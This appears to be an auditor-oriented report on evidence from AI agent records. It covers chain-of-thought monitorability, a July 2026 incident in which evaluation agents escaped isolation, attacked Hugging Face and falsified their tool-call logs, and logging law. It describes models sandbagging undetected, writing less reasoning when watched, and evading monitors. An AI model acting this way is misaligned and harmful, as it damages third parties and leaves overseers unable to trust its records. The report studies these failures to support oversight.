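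Redwood, an AI safety research non-profit, concluded that Anthropic's processes were inadequate and that the errors had significantly reduced confidence in the models' reasoning as evidence. It also noted that Anthropic's risk assessment relied little on monitorability, and that Anthropic had been open about the errors. One of the reviewers guessed that the errors were not the main reason Claude models wrote down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models did. Training on a model's visible answers may also shape its reasoning if the model doesn't sharply distinguish between answers and reasoning.

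Redwood suggested that inspecting 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have revealed the larger error. If that error affected 8% of episodes, the chance that at least one of the 100 samples contained it was over 99.9%. For the smaller error, the chance was at most 1%, so a developer would need an automated check to find it.

The same review praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake, but OpenAI later found that it had not. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders saw chains of thought during the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of OpenAI's Instant and mini models, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found "no clear reductions" in monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

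Redwood examined that conclusion in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training runs. OpenAI's main evidence that the accidental grading did little harm was that access to the reasoning had no measurable effect on the grader's scores and that the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant. Redwood mostly agreed, and its reviewer estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised.

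Doubt remains about rare statements. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader marked down only those runs. They would make up 15 in every million runs (Redwood's figure is ten times higher because of an arithmetic error). The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning. OpenAI's comparison of graders could not have detected so small an effect, and its monitorability tests might not have changed. Redwood considered such harm unlikely, at perhaps 3%, but there was so much training that even a tiny influence could matter.

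An auditor relying on the absence of a confession should therefore ask the provider whether graders saw the model's reasoning, in how much of the training, and on which kinds of tasks. The auditor should also ask this about any earlier models whose output the provider used as training data, since the new model may inherit their behavior.

### What developers have disclosed about current models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026), a report on the new model's safety tests, disclosed a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the chain of thought compared with earlier models. Even monitors with access to everything did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

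OpenAI also tested Astra under conditions designed to make monitoring fail. When researchers instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught every successful attack. When researchers also told Astra that someone was reading its reasoning, the monitor caught substantially fewer, even though nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. Some of the attacks then had no written reasoning. A monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions still caught every attack.

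The actions were less useful for detecting deliberate underperformance, because a wrong answer looks the same in the log whether or not it is deliberate. OpenAI instructed models to get questions wrong on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried to underperform secretly.

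Tasks that required long reasoning gave a more reassuring result. Astra could not secretly solve difficult mathematics problems while doing other work, because a monitor always found the reasoning. OpenAI took this as evidence that the model cannot conceal complex reasoning in ordinary text, and that the risk may be largely limited to tasks it can do without writing much down. *Astra is hard to monitor* counters that the monitor had been told to look for irrelevant mathematics, which is easier than searching for an unknown kind of misconduct.

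However, models can do a growing range of tasks with little written reasoning. AISI tested Astra on competition mathematics without any chain of thought. It estimated that Astra could solve half of the problems that take about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. AISI also found that Astra's reasoning was still generally understandable, but more compressed than its predecessors', with more unclear phrases. It did not test whether Astra could evade monitors in practice.

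AISI found that on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from what OpenAI's service returned. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a missing summary that the model did no reasoning at that step, or that the operator deleted the summary.

The cause of Astra's decline is in dispute. Tomek Korbak, a co-author of OpenAI's study of controllability, attributed it to greater intelligence and ruled out direct training pressure on the reasoning and changes to the model's architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large for greater intelligence alone to explain. The cause matters to auditors because developers can correct a training error in the next model, whereas an effect of intelligence would probably get worse. OpenAI concluded in its *Safety overview* (2026) that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

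According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), the other leading developers have reported smaller problems. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though the model's reasoning was still legible and informative. After adjusting for length, Google DeepMind found that the model had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. It reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than Mythos Preview under the most effective prompt. Anthropic's automated audits consistently found some unfaithful reasoning, but less in more powerful models.

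These statements can't be ranked because the companies used different tests and definitions and mostly assessed their own models. Davies and Bearman's survey stops at mid-October 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. An auditor whose agent runs on either model should start with that model's system card.

### Five conditions to check

Davies and Bearman describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions. They picked one indicator for each from a list of 21 candidates, judging them by how informative and how practical to disclose they were. The conditions can serve an auditor as a checklist:

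| Condition | How it can fail | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex work | It does the reasoning internally | Access to the raw text for a qualified outsider, and relevant details of the model's architecture |
| 2. People can read the text | The language becomes compressed or strange | Ratings of how easily a person can follow it, from 0 to 4 |
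| 3. The text reflects the actual reasoning | The model justifies a decision it has already made, or the text aids the computation without describing it | Several faithfulness tests, from before and after the final stages of training |
| 4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or a biased argument in the text misleads it | The share of harmful runs it misses, and how the tested monitor differs from the one in use |
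| 5. The text adds something to the actions | The text is too poor to help, or the actions alone are enough | Results for monitors that read the text, the actions, and both |

The order is useful when several indicators worsen together, because the earliest failure is the most likely cause. For example, if a model has stopped writing out its reasoning, a better monitor will not recover it.

Condition 3 needs more than one test. Changing a hint in the prompt can reveal a justification the model made up after reaching its answer, but it would not reveal text that helps the model compute without describing the computation. To detect that kind of text, researchers alter or remove parts of the chain of thought and measure whether performance drops.

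Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer had reported all five indicators, though each had been reported by at least one. The first condition is the hardest for an ordinary auditor to check. Providers withhold raw reasoning partly because competitors could train models on it, so auditors usually have to trust the provider's figures for the other conditions. Several developers have already given the evaluation group METR raw chains of thought for a pilot risk assessment. Davies and Bearman recommend similar access for evaluators who work inside the companies or for an independent verification body.

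### Incriminating passages and clean chains of thought

An incriminating passage seems to be stronger evidence than a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it, because a model has little reason to invent misconduct but may leave out real misconduct for many reasons. Whether the same holds for a monitor's verdicts depends on how often it misses real cases and how often it raises false alarms.

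The table gives three invented monitors. In each case, the auditor starts by thinking misconduct as likely as not.

| Real cases caught | False alarms among innocent runs | Probability of misconduct after a flag | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 95% | 30% | 76% | 7% |
| 11% | 1% | 92% | 47% |

With the first monitor, a flag and a clean result are equally informative. With the second, a clean result is better evidence than a flag, because the monitor rarely misses anything but often raises false alarms. Only the third monitor fits the usual assumption, because its flags are strong evidence while a clean result barely changes the auditor's starting estimate of 50%.

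Real monitors have resembled both the second and the third. In most of Guan and colleagues' outcome tests on GPT-5 Thinking, the monitor caught most misconduct, and false alarms lowered its scores more than missed cases did. Some of these alarms were arguably right, since they flagged failed sabotage attempts that the test counted as innocent. The third resembles the monitor in OpenAI's test of Astra, which caught fewer than 11% of cases when the model was instructed to underperform secretly, though the third's 1% false-alarm rate is invented. The assumption is therefore safest for a model that can keep misconduct out of its reasoning and has some incentive to do so.

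A flag is also much weaker evidence when misconduct is rare. If only one run in 100 involves misconduct, a flag from the third monitor raises the probability from 1% to 10%, so nine out of ten flagged runs would involve no misconduct. An operator that screens thousands of runs should use flags to decide which runs to examine and not count them as findings.

An explicit passage can be better evidence than a monitor's flag if the auditor reads it alongside what the agent did next. If a model writes that it will choose a wrong answer and then does so, the passage and the action support each other. But a model may also consider cheating and decide against it, or mention a hint that had no effect on its answer. Guan and colleagues wrote examples of such harmless mentions to check that their monitor did not flag every mention of a hint, and it rarely flagged them. The auditor should quote the passage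 in full, include the tool calls that followed, and note whether the passage comes from the raw text or a summary. These precautions also matter for the Hugging Face incident, because its investigators relied heavily on quoted reasoning.

The strength of a clean chain of thought as evidence depends mostly on whether the misconduct would have required written reasoning. If an agent would have had to plan a complicated fraud over many steps, the absence of any such plan from its complete raw reasoning is fairly good evidence that it did not commit the fraud. Skipping nine files and reporting 40 takes no planning, so a clean chain of thought would be very little evidence that the agent hadn't done so. The auditor would still settle the question from the 31 fetches in the hosting service's log.

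## A worked examination: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible. From 8 July, agents stuck on those tasks left each other messages on an internal server for installing software, and found ways to reach the internet through it. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on its servers and copied private data. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

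OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research (Wijk and colleagues) spend six days at its offices examining the agents' behaviour. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chain of thought, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report.

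### Persons and form

OpenAI had built the models, run the agents and kept the records, so almost all the evidence came from one interested party. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset.

Agents on the message board chose their own names, and nothing stopped one agent from using another's. One agent admitted to impersonating another by accident. Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent, and became more confident only when they could trace messages to transcripts. On 13 July, at least 19 agents posted public keys and began signing their messages. They signed 429 messages in all, but nobody else confirmed which agent owned each key. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

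The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not recover these with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for points where an agent had seen the real time, for instance by running a command that prints it, and assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:30 at step 260, they would put step 220 at 10:10. The estimate would be badly wrong if one of those steps took most of the half hour.

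To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. Known times tend to cluster, so this test over-represented the easiest parts of the transcripts. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. The estimates were right to within seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten that lay between such points. Those last ten are too few to rule out larger errors in up to 26% of such cases, at 95% confidence, and none was at the start or end of a transcript.

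The times are good enough to establish the day, and usually the hour, of an event, but they are less reliable for deciding which agent did something first. Wijk and colleagues put the first command that an agent ran on Hugging Face's servers at around 16:00 on 11 July, while a passage of reasoning that OpenAI published gives 17:24. The two times may refer to different events or use different time zones, but an auditor who needed the exact order would have to find out why they differ. The two accounts also differ on how many working Hugging Face credentials an agent found on 10 July, with two in one and 14 in the other.

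### How much was missing

The message board gave the investigators a list of events that they could compare with the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random, leaving out file transfers, and had an AI agent search for the moment at which each was written. It found the exact action for 93. For six more it found the probable author but not the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or had lost some activity when the agent's machine was reset. It could not find an author for the last one. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, perhaps because it counts a message from an automatic script twice.)

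Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The sample supports both figures as best estimates. At 95% confidence, though, one unattributed message in 100 is compatible with agents outside the dataset having sent up to 4.7% of messages, and seven missing actions are compatible with the transcripts missing nearly 13% of actions. A separate estimate suggested that the resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity.

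These figures cover only what agents did on the main board. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's name, so the data could easily be missing an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. Agents also exchanged information through other parts of the server and outside services, though the investigators' searches suggested that this was a small minority of the communication.

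The same test had exposed a much bigger gap earlier. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators sampled 100 messages, identified 15 that concerned Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those to an author in that set. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and traced 25%. OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them the larger set. They learned only then that agents had successfully falsified some of the records, so a report based on the first set would have missed one of the most important facts about its own evidence.

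### Custody

OpenAI, which held the transcripts, attested that they were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. To verify this claim, the investigators would have needed evidence outside OpenAI's control, such as hashes deposited with a third party while the agents were running. The larger set of transcripts came from a simple search, which helped somewhat because outsiders can judge a stated rule better than a hand-picked selection, but OpenAI still ran the search.

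The copy of the message board may not match what agents originally posted. OpenAI made it on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the server twice, on 13 and 19 July, and could probably have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues thought such tampering unlikely, because agents had little reason to do it and the attempts the researchers saw had failed. However, they had no transcripts from the days after 13 July to check. OpenAI's staff were also cleaning up the same system on 20 July. According to OpenAI, they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. An auditor should ask whether the copy was made before or after this cleanup.

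Each of the 93 traced messages had a matching action in a transcript, which is some evidence that nobody had rewritten the board. But the sample came from the board itself, so it is no evidence against deletion. To check for deletion, the auditor would have to start from the transcripts and look for each post on the board. The investigators compiled a list of about 110,000 messages from the transcripts, but it probably included many failed posts, so a message missing from the board would not prove that someone had deleted it.

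An earlier message board might also still exist. OpenAI told the investigators that the board's messages were erased when it switched to a fresh server on 6 July. But OpenAI also reports that it took the old server offline the day before and preserved its storage. If that storage includes the messages, they could help explain how the agents learned to communicate, which this investigation did not cover.

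### What the falsified records do to the rest

Agents falsified tool-call records in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The true number is probably higher, because their search missed some cases they already had evidence of.

The damage to a claim depends on how much evidence supports it. Totals based on hundreds of transcripts hardly change. For example, about 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack. Excluding all 96 transcripts would change that share to 55% if all of those agents had joined, or 63% if none had. But a claim that rests on one tool result in one transcript now needs support from elsewhere, such as another agent's transcript or Hugging Face's own logs.

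The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks in the permitted way. This gave them an incentive to make their solutions look legitimate, so a record of a legitimate solution is less trustworthy than a record of an attack on Hugging Face, which would have counted against the agent.

Unusually, the chain of thought may be more trustworthy here than the tool-call log. The agents openly discussed falsifying their actions in their reasoning, and a search for attempts to manipulate the reasoning found none. The investigators do not know why the agents seemed to assume that the scorer would ignore their reasoning. Auditors should not expect agents to be this open again, particularly newer models whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

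### The AI that read the transcripts

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators estimate this used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running it, and the rest were running an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected them. They did find many errors:

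- One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.
- The first attempt to trace the 15 messages about Hugging Face found three authors, but a more careful search by OpenAI found six in the same transcripts.
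- An early search for deception missed the falsified tool-call records altogether.

Some errors favoured the agents under investigation. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader then suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, since other agents on the message board had approved it. Asking the same model again is therefore a poor check. A model from another developer might make different mistakes, though it would also need testing.

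### Measuring and correcting a reader's errors

An auditor can estimate how often an AI reader is wrong by having people check a random sample of the transcripts it has read. The sample must include transcripts in which the AI found nothing, or it will reveal false alarms but not missed cases. The people should use the same written definition as the AI and judge each transcript before seeing the AI's answer.

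Suppose that an AI reader searches 1,300 transcripts for falsified records and flags 100. People then check 50 of the flagged transcripts and 200 of the others. These figures are invented:

| AI reader's result | Transcripts | Checked by hand | Real cases in the sample | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 45 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 1,200 | 200 | 4 | 24 |
| Total | 1,300 | 250 | 49 | 114 |

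The corrected estimate is 114 transcripts, or 8.8%, instead of 100. The reader caught about 79% of the real cases (90 of 114). Most of the uncertainty comes from the second row. Four cases in 200 are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, so the reader might have missed between seven and 60 cases. Further checking should concentrate on the transcripts that the reader did not flag.

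If the auditor already has the reader's error rates from similar material, a formula gives the correction directly. The flagged share consists of real cases that the reader caught and innocent transcripts that it flagged by mistake. Rearranging this gives:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the actual investigation, the reader flagged 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7.4%, as containing falsified records. If it caught 80% of real cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the true share would be (7.4 − 1)/(80 − 1), or 8.1%. If it wrongly flagged 5%, the true share would be 3.2%. When a behaviour is rare, a small change in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. The investigators published neither rate for their main searches, so people reading their findings cannot make this correction.

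Rare events are also the hardest to rule out. Suppose the AI searched for attempts to alert a human, and people then checked 300 of the transcripts it had not flagged and found no such attempts. By the rule of three, the AI could still have missed attempts in up to 1% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 13 cases, which is more than the search found.

Correction also requires a settled definition. Wijk and colleagues report that at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates used looser criteria and were around 50%, so both could be accurate. Nobody can read millions of tokens by hand for every check, so in practice an auditor would sample sections of transcripts, and would then be measuring errors per section.

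### Grading the main conclusions

| Conclusion | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Strong | Hugging Face's own investigation found matching evidence |
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | Strong | A simple text search identified them, and sampled messages matched |
| About 700 joined the attack | Moderate | An AI reader classified them, with no published error rate |
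| Agents achieved things together that one agent could not | Moderate | The shared work is well documented, but nobody tested a single agent for comparison |
| Agents mainly wanted information about the scorer | Moderate to weak | An AI reader judged their motives, and the investigators had no time to check its labels carefully |
| Agents falsified records in at least 96 transcripts | Strong, as a minimum | The cases found were obvious, but the search missed others |
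| No agent erased earlier entries from its transcript | Weak | A successful attempt might have left no sign |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive humans | Weak | It depends on an AI reader that tended to excuse the agents |

The first conclusion has the best support because Hugging Face had separate records and different interests from OpenAI. When OpenAI contacted it on 20 July about credentials that the agents had collected, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. The transcripts show agents losing access on 13 July, the day Hugging Face reports shutting them out.

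Agreement between the two published reports is much weaker corroboration. Both rest largely on OpenAI's records, and OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' findings.

The reports differ somewhat on motive. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver, but also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. The investigators used an AI to read the reasoning of 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour of recruitment. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 and in solutions or other agents' work in 89, so most had both. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60%. Experiments could help settle this, such as telling agents exactly how the scorer works and seeing whether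 they still attack. But the investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had locked it away.

They argue that agents skilled enough to erase all the evidence of their erased entries would probably have left some less successful attempts behind. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a few successful erasures, and some of the machine resets had also removed recent entries.

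### Who controlled the investigation

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed seven questions with them. The terms excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how the company had responded. They also excluded the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted that METR had explicitly described the work as a brief review of specific questions, not a full search for root causes.

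As a result, much of what the public can learn about OpenAI's conduct comes from OpenAI. Some of it is unflattering, which makes it more credible. OpenAI admits that an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. It also reports that a security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run, and that the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

Claims in the company's favour need more scrutiny. OpenAI had not been running its reasoning monitors on these evaluations, but it says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the company had also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. If the monitors it tested included those improvements, the result is weak evidence of how well they would detect an unfamiliar kind of misconduct.

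OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Their private version had more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. Readers can't check these paraphrases against the originals. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

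Critics objected that an investigation on these terms could not be called independent, because OpenAI had chosen the scope, supplied the evidence and edited the result, and the investigators would need its goodwill to be invited back. Wijk and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They took no payment apart from the computing credit. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they say they stand by their findings.

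The admission is useful, but readers can't tell from it which decisions were affected. The best evidence of the investigators' independence is that they measured how much data was missing, reported the gap to OpenAI and ended up with roughly four times as many transcripts, although they had no similar leverage over the scope.

Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail and that it granted the outside access voluntarily. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has called for more in serious incidents, with outside researchers leading or reviewing investigations, running the models involved and analysing their training data. With that access, the investigators could have tested the agents' motives directly.

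### Anthropic's incidents and its risk report

Anthropic, by contrast, assessed its own incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

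The first finding is easier to accept from Anthropic because it counts against the company's own models. The second is harder to accept on Anthropic's word because it depends on how thoroughly the company searched and what its search could have missed. The claim that OpenAI's agents rarely tried to deceive humans also depends on a search, but outside investigators could describe the weaknesses of that search, and Anthropic's had no such investigators.

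METR's October 2026 review of a section of Anthropic's risk report shows how much outside access can matter. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

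METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version could therefore have given too favourable an impression even if every example in it was accurate. In the OpenAI case, the investigators gave a general assurance that the redactions did not hide anything important. METR instead disclosed which way the withheld examples had moved its opinion, so readers who cannot see them can still lower their own estimate of Anthropic's monitoring.

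## Comparing current logging rules and attestation proposals

The investigators at OpenAI saw only the records that the company agreed to provide. Most auditors will likewise depend on what an operator chose or was required to keep. EU rules that will require some operators to keep agent logs do not apply yet.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the company that uses it the deployer, so an agent's operator is normally the deployer.

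The main rule, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people notice risks and major changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor it. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of an agent that sorts job applications has to work out which events are relevant.

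Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the retention rule for providers, and paragraph 6 of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* gives the matching rule for deployers. Both must keep logs that are under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The condition about control matters for agents, but the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26* omits it. A company that built Claude Code into a high-risk system would have the transcripts on its own machines, so it would have to keep them beyond the default 30 days. It would not have to keep the raw chain of thought, because that stays on Anthropic's servers.

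None of these three duties applies today. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the EU's Official Journal nine days before that date, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The wording of the three articles did not change.

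A system already on the market by then is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Agents often get a new model every few months, and the regulation doesn't specify whether that counts as a significant change. If it does, the exemption will be short-lived. Many agents will never fall under the logging rules. Reviewing 40 files of code for faults is probably not a high-risk use, so the software company in the example could lawfully keep no log of it.

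Where the three articles apply, they require logs to be recorded and kept, but they don't require tampering to be detectable. A plaintext file that any employee could edit would satisfy their wording if the system wrote it automatically and the company kept it for long enough. The Act's cybersecurity requirements, in Article 15, are mainly about attacks by unauthorised outsiders, so even if a regulator argued that they extend to logs, they may not cover a company that edits its own.

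The 2026 regulation also gives the European Commission's AI Office stronger powers to obtain records. With some exceptions, the office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which should include Codex and Claude Code. Under the new Article 75a, its officials can inspect a provider's premises, copy and seal records, question staff and order the provider to retain data. They can't use these powers to enforce Article 12 until it applies in December 2027. After that, the retention orders may be especially useful because the office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but the minimum period for keeping logs is six months.

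### The ISO standard and the Internet-Drafts

Article 12 leaves most of the detail to technical standards, and the most relevant one is ISO/IEC 24970. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the standard covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage. A related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier enquiry stage. According to VDE, a German technical association, the European draft covers how to choose which events to log and what to put in the instructions for use, and refers to the ISO text for help.

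The ISO standard's status may have changed since June. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an undated project entry from the German standards body, already uses the designation "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but lists the German edition as planned. An operator that claims to follow the standard should therefore be able to name the edition it used.

Following either text does not yet bring a legal advantage. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to meet the requirements of the AI Act that the standard covers. As of its 21 October 2026 update, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one such published standard, on quality management.

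Some vendors may offer Internet-Drafts as a substitute. Sharif's Agent Audit Trail, Stone's format for packaging sessions, and Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture for delegation are all proposals by individuals, and the IETF has not adopted any of them as a standard. The Agent Audit Trail is marked "Standards Track", but this is only the status its author hopes for, and the draft expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. It also misdescribes the law it is meant to help with. It gives the old start date of August 2026, although it came out after the postponement, and it presents Article 12(2) as requiring logs to conform to recognised standards, which the article doesn't do.

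### The Singapore Consensus

The fullest official guidance on agents' records is voluntary. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio and colleagues, came from a meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes that Singapore convened in May 2026. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents has ten principles. One is auditability, meaning that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run.

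The guidance divides the work between three parties:

- Developers of agents should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. They should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.
- Deployers should protect the logs, make them tamper-evident and set up alerts.
- Whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents should keep their records consistent with each other, including across companies.

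The advice to log everything goes well beyond Article 12, and parts of it will be hard to follow because developers who use a closed model can't log its raw reasoning. Bengio and colleagues also relay Google's warning that logs need their own security because they can contain sensitive inputs. Logging everything will make an operator's logs a more attractive target for thieves.

The companion report describes regulators and standards bodies as converging on automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive audit trails, but the official texts it quotes call for less. Article 12 of the AI Act calls for automatic recording, a Chinese framework calls for operators to maintain operational logs, and the OECD's principles call for traceability. None of the quoted passages mentions tamper evidence, so an operator that adopts it is following expert advice, and an auditor should not report its absence as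 a breach of the AI Act.

### Agent records in US courts

US federal courts have no special rules for agents' logs, so the general Federal Rules of Evidence apply. A party that offers a log must first authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the party claims. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party can do this by describing the process that made the record and showing that it produces accurate results. For example, an engineer might explain how the harness writes each entry and show that a test with known calls produced the right log.

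Since December 2017, the engineer has been able to do much of this in writing. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify a record that an electronic system generated. Rule 902(14) allows the same for data copied from a device or file, usually on the basis that the copy and the original have the same hash. The other side must have notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate. Neither rule establishes that the contents are true. If an operator edits a log before copying it, the copy's hash will still match that of the edited log.

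The other likely objection is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied its information, at or near the time of the event. The business must have kept the record in the course of regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A custodian or other qualified witness must confirm this, in person or by certificate. The other side can still defeat the exception by showing that the source of the information or the way the record was prepared was untrustworthy.

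A tool-call log may not need the hearsay exception, because the rules of evidence define a statement as something a person asserts. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker on a Google Earth image, showing where border agents had arrested the defendant, was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically from the coordinates. The court added that a marker placed and labelled by hand would have been hearsay. By the same reasoning, an entry showing that the harness fetched refunds.py at 10:02 is machine output, and any dispute should be about whether the machine worked properly. A customer's e-mail stored in the same log is still a person's statement and needs its own exception.

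The final report is harder to classify. No person wrote it, so a court might treat it as machine output too, but it contains claims and judgments like a witness's. Showing that the harness copied the text correctly doesn't show that the agent reviewed 40 files. The business-records exception is hard to apply because a language model is not obviously "someone with knowledge", and an opponent could cite the error rates found in such reports to argue that the method is untrustworthy. If an employee checks the report and signs it, the employee makes the statement and can answer questions about it.

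Why a party offers the report also matters. A customer who wants to prove only that the operator promised a complete review isn't relying on the report's truth, so the hearsay rule doesn't exclude it. An operator has a weaker case for admission if it asks an agent to write an account after an accident and then offers that account in its own defence. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as an ordinary business record because its main use was in litigation.

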